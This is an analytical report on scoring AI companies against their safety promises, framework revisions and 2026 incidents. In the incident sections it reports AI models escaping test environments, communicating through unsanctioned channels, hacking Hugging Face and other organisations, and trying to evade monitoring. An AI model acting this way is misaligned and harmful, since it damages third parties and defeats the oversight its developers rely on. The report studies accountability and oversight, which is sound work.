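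As of early December 2026, Congress has not overridden the state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has contested every federal move towards preemption since Trump's December order and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state's law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the midterm elections won't end the patchwork of state rules but could lead to a federal standard.

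The companies that wanted preemption have therefore failed in Congress for a year and a half, despite support from the president and tens of millions of dollars in election spending. Corporate influence on a future federal law will be easier to trace than influence on the White House framework, because anyone can compare the law with the blueprint OpenAI published on 2 June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology noted in a commentary that the blueprint came out the same week as the Obernolte and Trahan draft.

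## Scoring companies against their promises

Companies' promises are harder to check than changes to a draft law. Legislatures publish drafts that anyone can compare, but researchers checking promises work mainly from the companies' own documents. Several teams have used these documents to score or grade companies. The results are useful, but they mostly reflect what companies report about themselves, which is narrower than what most readers will assume they measure.

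### From a promise to a score

The third of the 2023 White House commitments concerns model weights, which a thief could use to run a model without the developer's safeguards. The companies promised to protect them by "storing and working with the weights in an appropriately secure environment", by "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it", and by setting up a "robust insider threat detection program". Wang and colleagues turned each of these phrases into an indicator, a checkable question worth one point. A company gets the point only if its own published documents show that it has done what the phrase describes.

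The other seven commitments went through the same process, which produced 30 indicators in all. Scoring 16 companies on each indicator required 480 decisions. The researchers gathered blog posts, technical reports, policies and safety frameworks the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They excluded press reports, leaks and outside analyses, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. Two researchers scored every item separately, each giving a source and a quotation, and the whole team settled disagreements.

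The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or about 76%, compared with the 50% expected if both had tossed coins. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments. The disagreement matters most where companies' scores are close. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%, and Anthropic second with 24, so a different ruling on one indicator could have made them equal. Apple came last with 4 points. The average score was 53%.

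Companies did worst on the security of model weights. The paper's summary gives an average of 17%, with zeros for 11 of the 16 companies, but its detailed tables give 23% and ten zeros. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, a data analysis company, which has all three points in the tables and none in the text. At most six companies had published anything that earned a point.

The ranking also depends on how much each promise counts. Public reporting has seven indicators and the promise on outside reports of vulnerabilities has two, so reporting counts three and a half times as much. With this weighting, Google leads Microsoft by 77% to 73%. If all eight promises counted equally, Microsoft would lead by 74% to 72%.

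Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership earned some companies a point for sharing information about risks, but a point or two out of 30 can't explain a gap of 33 percentage points. The members may well be more careful, but they are also mostly large companies with staff to write the kind of document that earns points. The scores don't distinguish between these two explanations.

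### What a zero means

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate published evidence. A company that protects its model weights well but publishes nothing about it can therefore score the same as one that protects them badly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they scored disclosure anyway because the companies had made their promises in public and had spoken in favour of transparency.

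Suppose that a company's documents show that it meets 18 of 30 indicators and fails 4, and don't mention the other 8.

| Treatment of the 8 silent items | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 18 ÷ 30 | 60% |
| Leave them out | 18 ÷ 22 | 82% |
| Assume the company meets all of them | 26 ÷ 30 | 87% |

The company's true rate of compliance is between 60% and 87%. It would be 82% only if the company did about as well on the items it doesn't discuss as on the ones it does. That seems optimistic, because companies have more reason to publish good news than bad.

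Leaving out the items on which a company has disclosed nothing also rewards concealment. If this company withdrew the documents that reveal its 4 failures, its score would rise from 82% to 100%. Wang and colleagues instead count undisclosed items as failures, so withdrawing the documents would gain the company nothing. Under this rule, a company can raise its score by publishing evidence but can't lower it by admitting a failure. However, the score is only the minimum rate at which a company keeps its word, and readers can easily mistake it for the actual rate.

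The choice of rule can also reverse a ranking. A second company that publishes everything and meets 21 of the 30 indicators scores 70% under either rule. It ranks ahead of the first company if the rule counts undisclosed items as failures and behind it if the rule excludes them, though either company might actually be the better one.

A company can also gain points from promises that don't apply to it. The average score for watermarking was 92%, and 14 companies got full marks, but only eight of the 16 made models that produce sound or images. The other eight each received four points because the promise didn't apply to them. Apple did make such models and got none of these points. If it hadn't made them, its total would have been 8 points instead of 4. On weight security, by contrast, a company that hardly trains models gets zero unless it describes how it protects their weights. Wang and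 colleagues recommend tailoring future commitments to what each company does.

### Clauses that resist scoring

Some promises use verbs that almost any conduct could satisfy. The White House signatories "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" and to "protecting children". For the first promise, Wang and colleagues looked for documents showing that a company had such a team and gave it adequate resources or authority, and only Google and Inflection passed. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned a point on the second promise by working with two child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

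Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, show how differently people can read the same commitment. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first signing, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a programme could exclude many problems with models and still arguably comply. Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's programmes excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards, and OpenAI's excluded all problems with its models. Yet Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI and Microsoft full marks on this commitment. OpenAI may have changed its programme by the end of 2024, or the two assessments may have applied different standards.

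Companies can interpret vague promises in their own favour. Meta said it had met the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers wanted evidence that it had shared more than what was already public. Salesforce cited a bug bounty programme without saying that it covered the company's AI systems.

Many promises have no deadline. The signatories said they "will also develop tools or APIs" for checking whether their systems had produced a given image or recording, but gave no date. A company without such a tool can always say it is still working on one. The watermarking promise applies only to systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed", so a company has no obligation to watermark anything until it finishes developing its watermark.

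Promises to publish documentation are also hard to score. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model in March 2025 and published its model card, the standard document on a model's tests and limits, some weeks later. Whether the card was late depends on what counts as a release. Other companies published less. By the end of 2024, only five of the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments had reported safety evaluations in enough detail to satisfy Wang and colleagues.

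A specific deadline makes even a small lapse easier to identify. Anthropic's first safety framework required evaluations every three months. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished three days late and admits that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months, saying that rushing made the tests worse. A critic could argue that the company changed the rule after breaking it, but outsiders can debate this only because the original promise set a specific deadline and the company reported missing it.

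Promises can also depend on what rivals do. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise applies if Anthropic has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". To score it, an outsider would have to know what other companies are training in secret, and what Anthropic knows about it. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information itself. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. This has some logic, because one more seller of a dangerous capability may add little danger. But in practice, the company that wants to release its model will decide whether the two are similar.

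Scorecards also give credit for things companies would have done anyway. All 16 companies earned the point for "Publicly report model or system capabilities", which is unsurprising because companies advertise their capabilities. All 16 also earned a point for joining a forum on safety standards, because they all belonged to the same government-run consortium. To show that the commitments changed anything, researchers would need a score for the same companies from before July 2023, which the study doesn't have. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should have to report what they did differently because of each promise.

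Secrecy about security is harder to object to, since a detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help a thief. Still, at least one company passed each of the three indicators on weight security, so the others could probably reveal a little more safely. For example, a company can say that it has a programme for detecting insider threats without explaining how the programme works.

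Anthropic's current policy requires the company to disclose each redaction in its public risk reports, and the company aims to give a brief reason for each. If a report covers a model that can largely automate AI research, and the redactions would stop a reader from judging the risk, an outside reviewer must see the hidden material. Anthropic decides whether a model meets that description, and its leaders or trustees decide whether the redactions are serious enough to require review. For other reports, outside review is optional unless the trustees ask for it.

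### Promises that change

Companies often change their safety frameworks, so conduct that violates one version may comply with the next, for example because the company has withdrawn the relevant promise.

Anthropic published its framework in September 2023 and rewrote it in October 2024 and February 2026. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stronger protections for the most dangerous models are in the industry-wide list, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

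Anthropic's reason is that overall risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It still says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it is hard for a scorer to judge whether a company has kept that commitment.

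Smaller changes also loosened the policy. In May 2025 Anthropic removed the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders from its main security standard. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the greater danger was large numbers of users getting past its safeguards. In July 2026 it stopped promising unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead. It said a growing company needs to restrict its most sensitive information.

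Other parts became stricter. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months with an overall assessment of the danger. It must also say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. It publishes safety goals and publicly grades itself on them. About once a year, an outside firm must check whether it followed its main procedures. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, can demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers.

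The new policy therefore strengthens the rules on what Anthropic must publish but weakens those on when it must stop. The company could score higher on a scorecard that counts documents, even after withdrawing its most important promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that nobody will follow in practice. It also warns that the reports still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

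OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework was also mixed. The company had previously said it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk, according to Fortune, but now it could release a "high" risk one with appropriate safeguards. It also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and said it would deal with political misuse through its terms of service and by monitoring users.

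On the stricter side, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) made AI self-improvement a separate category and required safeguards for the most dangerous models during development, even if the company never planned to release them. If a model reached the top level, Critical, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company explained that its earlier models had been too weak to cause severe harm and that stronger ones would need protections planned in advance. In the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic found the new structure more sensible but complained that OpenAI hadn't said how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, which left the document "not much of a commitment" in substance.

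OpenAI first had to apply the rule on halting in the summer of 2026. On 7 August it determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might be at the Critical level for hacking. Eleven days later, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in some training and said that its largest planned run was still on hold, though smaller-scale training continued. It restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later, as its *Safety overview* (2026) records.

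A strict scorer would say that OpenAI broke its promise, because some training continued while the company suspected that the model was Critical. A lenient scorer would say that OpenAI kept it, because the duty to halt begins only when a model reaches the threshold and ends when OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which it had done by the time it confirmed the rating. Both readings fit the text, and under both the company decides when the duty begins and ends.

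OpenAI did delay parts of Astra's development, and it estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work being monitored. But the two-week pause came after one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, so the incident may have prompted it more than the framework did. OpenAI has since said that it needs an approach that goes beyond the current framework, and that it will revise the document.

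Google DeepMind has mostly added to its Frontier Safety Framework. The first version, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research (*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies). In February 2025 the company added measures against deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims (AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*). The September 2025 version also covered harmful manipulation and more of the company's internal use of its models (iTnews, *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*). In announcing it, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) said the company wanted to stay ahead of emerging risks.

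In April 2026 Google DeepMind raised its security standard for models that people might misuse, requiring more protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, calls it an improvement but finds the new governance section thin and says the company still relies on its own judgement. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, Google DeepMind says its security measures bring their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them.

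A company can expand its safety framework to cover more dangers while promising less about each. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as companies that have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model approached certain red lines. Its reviewers call this "moving goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the finding to mean that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. California's law only partly fills the gap, because a developer can still loosen its own framework.

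By December 2026 OpenAI was making much the same argument as Anthropic. It proposed that developers agree on shared thresholds, because a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The argument may be right, but it also gives each company an excuse not to act alone in the meantime.

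### Why the indexes disagree

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts gave nine companies letter grades in six areas, based on evidence on 37 indicators that included the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

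The letter grades exaggerate some differences. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below the C+ boundary. The reviewers' own views also affect the grades. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, one of the groups behind California's SB 53. That doesn't make the grades wrong, but an expert who thinks companies should stop before building certain systems will mark a withdrawn pause pledge more harshly than one who thinks pauses are futile.

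The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much companies disclose. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including ones on training data, computing power and the effects of a model's use. The average score was 40 out of 100, with IBM at the top and xAI and Midjourney at the bottom, according to aicatnews' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

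The average score fell from 58 in the previous edition, but the drop may overstate how much more secretive companies became. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, made several old ones harder and scored four companies for the first time. If nine returning companies had stayed at 58 and four new ones had scored 20, the average would have fallen to 46 without any company disclosing less.

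Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) reports that seven companies submitted a transparency report on their main model, and that the index's own team assembled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. The table shows this alongside the results of two other scorecards.

| Company | White House promises, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Safety, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Wrote its own report for the 2025 Transparency Index |
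|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1st of 16 (83%) | 2nd of 9 (C) | Yes |
| Anthropic | 2nd (80%) | 1st (C+) | No |
| Google | 3rd (77%) | 3rd (C) | Yes |
| Meta | Joint 5th (67%) | 4th (D+) | Yes |
| IBM | 7th (53%) | Not graded | Yes |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 7th (F) | No |
| Mistral | Not a signatory | 9th (F) | No |

OpenAI and Anthropic rank in opposite order on the two scorecards mainly because the scorecards cover different things. The White House list included promises to help with problems such as cancer and climate change, to support education and to help citizens understand AI. OpenAI earned two of the three points for these and Anthropic none. On the remaining 27 indicators, Anthropic would lead by 89% to 85%. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade such work separately, but its reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", a subject that the White House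 promises don't mention. The 18 months between the two assessments also matter.

IBM led the Transparency Index but came only seventh on the White House promises. Wang and colleagues gave it 86% for public reporting and zero in each of three areas: testing by simulated attack, security of model weights, and outside reporting of vulnerabilities. A company can describe thoroughly how it built a model while publishing almost nothing about how it tests and protects it against attacks. Anthropic, by contrast, left the writing of its Transparency Index report to the index's team, but still received the Future of Life Institute's highest grade for sharing information, a B+.

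Changes in rank can also be misleading. Between the last two editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. But the companies in fifth, sixth and seventh place scored 0.88, 0.87 and 0.65 on a scale that goes above 4, so a small change in the evidence could change their order.

The simplest check on the Seoul commitments is whether a company has published a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers that had, in an edition published before Anthropic rewrote its framework in 2026. METR, a research nonprofit that studies how to evaluate AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, so it has some stake in their success. Its count shows that the idea spread well beyond the first few companies, but not whether the frameworks restrain anyone, because an empty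 framework would count as much as a demanding one.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examines how well 13 organisations document the effects of their models after release, including how people use them and what goes wrong. The researchers reviewed more than 150 documents, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Partnership on AI found uneven progress and warned that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly direct information to private channels. California's confidential incident reports are an example. If a company starts telling regulators more and the public less, its score on a public scorecard will fall even though regulators are better informed.

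### What the promises changed

A company can score 53% and still be doing more than it did before it signed. When *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven White House signatories about their progress after a year, six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the magazine's findings, the companies had taken some technical steps, such as watermarking and testing models with simulated attacks, and had invested in safety research, but had done less to share information and let outsiders report problems. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed agreements that let a US government institute examine their models directly. These agreements are a more substantial change than publishing a new web page, though the companies might have signed them without the 2023 promises.

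OpenAI says its framework led it to strengthen safeguards, expand testing and add security controls when its models approached the high level for biology in June 2025. Anthropic likewise considers its policy a successful "forcing function", a public goal that makes teams finish safety work they might otherwise postpone. Only insiders can say how much of this work would have happened anyway, but the companies' claim is plausible because a manager who wants money for security can point to a published policy that requires it.

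Scorecards can also change how companies behave. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading developers answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time in late 2025. For the 2024 edition of the Transparency Index, each developer disclosed previously unpublished information on nearly 17 indicators, on average.

Supporters who spoke to Transformer also valued the speed and flexibility of voluntary commitments, which let policymakers see how possible rules work in practice. Anthropic's early policy, for example, required tests with a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in a model's effective training computation. A year later the company reported that its evaluation methods couldn't reliably establish any such margin, and dropped the number. If a legislature had copied the original rule into law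 in 2023, developers would have had a legal duty that nobody knew how to meet.

The laws that followed have not made all of the promises legally binding. OpenAI (2026) explains that the company now publishes a separate document on its obligations under California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. The legal document covers harmful manipulation, a risk close to the one that OpenAI had removed from its voluntary framework a year earlier. Anthropic also handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents. California can punish a developer for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, but OpenAI's promise to halt development and Anthropic's promise to delay may be enforceable only if the companies have repeated them in those frameworks.

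## Incidents, leaks and insiders' reports

Scorecards based on public documents leave out what a company chooses not to publish. Some of it comes out anyway when a victim notices a break-in, an employee talks to a reporter, or a prosecutor demands documents. This evidence is valuable because the company didn't choose it. But it is a biased sample, since some companies' failures are much easier to discover than others'.

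Public counts of failures can make the safest developer look the worst. Suppose one developer has 20 serious failures in a year, finds 15 of them by searching its records, and publishes all 15. A second has 60 and publishes none, but an unhappy employee leaks 4. A third also has 60, and none are published or leaked. The public would know of 15 failures at the first company, 4 at the second and none at the third.

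On 30 July 2026, Anthropic announced that its models had hacked into three organisations during security tests. It found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, PBS reported. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the earliest case dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. If Anthropic hadn't searched, or had kept quiet, the public might never have known. Another developer may have no such incidents on record because its models behave better or because it hasn't looked.

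### The Hugging Face break-in

Anthropic was searching because of an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models got out of their closed test environment, worked together through channels they weren't meant to have, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Under its safety framework, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6, one of the models involved in these tests, as a High risk for hacking. According to Fortune (2026), this rating should bring tighter security and protections against a model that behaves deceptively or unpredictably during heavy internal use. But an unreleased research model did most of the damage, and OpenAI had run the tests with weaker safeguards than it gives its public products, to see what the models could do.

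Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two other supporters of AI whistleblowers complain that OpenAI acknowledged the incident only after the victim had spoken. That is true, but OpenAI says it didn't know any earlier, which suggests poor monitoring more than concealment. A better example for Koch's argument is the German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents hijacked. Koch and the co-writers say OpenAI kept quiet about that incident for weeks, until outside investigators found it.

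OpenAI disclosed in a long technical report on 26 August that an internal team had seen some of the misbehaviour in late May, and that on-call staff had let the tests continue after a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July hadn't known about the agents' communications or understood their significance. Anyone who read these documents at the end of August would probably have concluded that the warning signs hadn't reached the right people.

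### The reports of September 2026

On 29 September the *New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in, worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards, according to the report as published in Business Standard, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Reporters saw the messages, but the claim that no measures followed rests on the employees' word, so the evidence for it is weaker. Independent security researchers also told the newspaper that they had found flaws exposing OpenAI's internal communications, and that the company had at first disregarded them.

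OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts on the flaws researchers report. He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve faster. His reply appears in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the report.

OpenAI's August account described a failure to share information between teams, whereas the emails describe executives who were told that monitoring was weak and put the schedule first. Both accounts can be true, because the executives who got the emails may not have handled the July incident, and a general warning about monitoring doesn't predict a particular attack. Still, nobody could have guessed from the August documents that the emails existed. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity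 incidents’* that twenty House Democrats later complained that OpenAI's 31 August reply to Congress hadn't mentioned the warnings either. The outside review by METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, was unlikely to cover the warnings, because OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

In late October OpenAI said that its new monitors, run on a replay of the events, had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That suggests the employees had identified a real weakness, although it is easier to detect an attack with a monitor built afterwards than to catch it the first time.

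Three days before the *Times* story, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The models had tried to get past safeguards, leave their test environments or avoid monitoring, both in internal tests and in the real world. The story relied on unnamed sources, who said most of the incidents weren't known to have caused real-world harm.

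The number is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's three incidents in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, even 10,000 incidents would take 470 million runs, so the two counts must measure different things. Anthropic's July review looked for models that had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed. The total in the Axios story includes failed attempts and tests in which a company was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In one such test, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs, but it couldn't complete the task any other way. Anthropic had published that figure, so its readers knew that its models sometimes attempt such things, though they couldn't have known how many cases the companies were examining.

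OpenAI replied that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had reviewed its agents' activity more slowly than it would have liked. Anthropic had commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour.

| What the public learned | When (2026) | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
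| Somebody had broken into Hugging Face | 16 July | The victim announced it |
| OpenAI's models had done it | 21 July | OpenAI announced it |
| Anthropic's models had hacked three organisations | 30 July | Anthropic announced it |
| OpenAI had missed warning signs in May and June | August | OpenAI disclosed it |
| OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki | Early September | Outside investigators found it |
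| The two companies were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents | 26 September | Unnamed sources told Axios |
| OpenAI executives had set aside two employees' warnings | 29 September | The *New York Times* saw emails |

The developers had not announced four of these seven facts when they first came out, including the only one about what executives had been told.

### What an incident proves

A failure can happen while a company is keeping its promises. Developers promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, and the three hacks Anthropic disclosed happened during such tests. If outsiders treat every reported failure as a broken promise, companies will have a reason to test less or report less of what they find.

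A company can also do what it promised and still disappoint the people who relied on it. In 2024 OpenAI finished its safety tests of the GPT-4o model in one week, and some of its safety staff felt pressed to meet a launch date management had already set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. A White House spokeswoman, quoted in the Sun Journal, responded that President Biden expected companies to meet their voluntary commitments on independent testing and transparency. Those commitments didn't specify how long a test should take, and the employees' complaint was about how OpenAI did the tests.

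A company can also break a promise without hurting anyone. No victim then reports the breach, so an outsider has to notice it by comparing the promise with the company's website. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the group's view that this may have broken SB 53.

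The Hugging Face break-in did real harm, and experts still disagree about whether it violated OpenAI's framework. One told Fortune that if the models' behaviour didn't count as Critical, the framework's top level, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked. The safeguards failed, but the framework can be read in different ways on whether OpenAI had promised better ones for an unreleased model under test.

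### How the facts come out

A legal duty to report incidents should reduce the bias towards open companies, because secretive ones have to report too. California's SB 53 contains such a duty, but according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, it didn't cover the OpenAI hack. Under SB 53, the theft of model weights or loss of control of a model is a reportable incident only if somebody is killed or injured. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, though the public may learn as little from these reports as from California's confidential ones. Companies also can't report incidents they haven't noticed, and OpenAI took about a week to discover that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

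OpenAI now wants stronger legal duties for AI companies. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September it asked Congress for mandatory national rules that would include incident reporting (Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). OpenAI may have changed its mind because of the break-in. It also has less to lose from new rules than before, since its own failures are already public and the rules would expose its rivals' failures too.

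Outside testers sometimes find incidents that a developer has not reported. A few days after Anthropic's announcement, two testing organisations described further cases involving models from Anthropic and OpenAI. One of the organisations, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had documented 19 unsanctioned actions, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

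Prosecutors can demand internal documents even when no one inside a company wants to talk. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August 2026. California's did the same, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported, and sued the company in November. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) says the suit blames the hack on a lack of safeguards. Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, quotes the attorney general's accusation that OpenAI made agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary" to protect users. No court has tested that claim yet. If the case continues, it could bring out more emails like those the *Times* saw. But prosecutors mostly investigate companies whose failures are already known, so lawsuits add detail about those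 companies and reveal little about others.

A company that sells shares to the public has to warn investors about serious risks, and they can sue if it misleads them. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic warned in its prospectus, which leaked in September 2026, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company has little reason to play down dangers in such a document, but it has a reason to list every danger its lawyers can think of, because a warning is a defence against later lawsuits. The list is therefore weak evidence of how likely each danger is. Altman has delayed OpenAI's share offering, which also delays its public prospectus.

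### Protection for insiders

Employees can reveal information that none of these documents contain, if they can bear the consequences of speaking. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology. Executives told the staff, but the public found out only in July 2024, after two people familiar with the incident spoke to the *New York Times*. The Star carried the story as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

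When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company was asking departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, which forbid a person to criticise the company. He refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. In September a former OpenAI employee, Saunders (2024), asked a Senate committee for legal protection for whistleblowers and a clear point of contact in government. Because such agreements discouraged people from speaking out, former employees' silence before 2024 was weak evidence that all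 was well.

The law still leaves large gaps because ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worry AI researchers aren't illegal. Federal law protects warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger only when government employees make them. Most state laws cover only reports of legal violations, though New York's covers more.

SB 53 protects some AI employees who report a violation of the law by a developer, or a danger large enough to meet its definition of a catastrophic risk. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people covered. The final text covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague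 with the power to act. The law doesn't mention journalists or outside researchers. An employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in might have had no protection, because the danger was too small.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to people who work in AI companies. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, this time including contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. They support both but think gaps remain.

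A dispute that autumn showed how hard it is to judge a claim of retaliation. On 1 October, two days after OpenAI's president signed the Accord, the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. Korbak says the only reason OpenAI gave was the way Korbak had communicated with METR, and that the company put nothing in writing. Balesni denies sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang says the stated reason was access to an executive's email, which the IT department had failed to remove. OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A research leader wrote in an internal memo that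 the company does not fire people for raising concerns.

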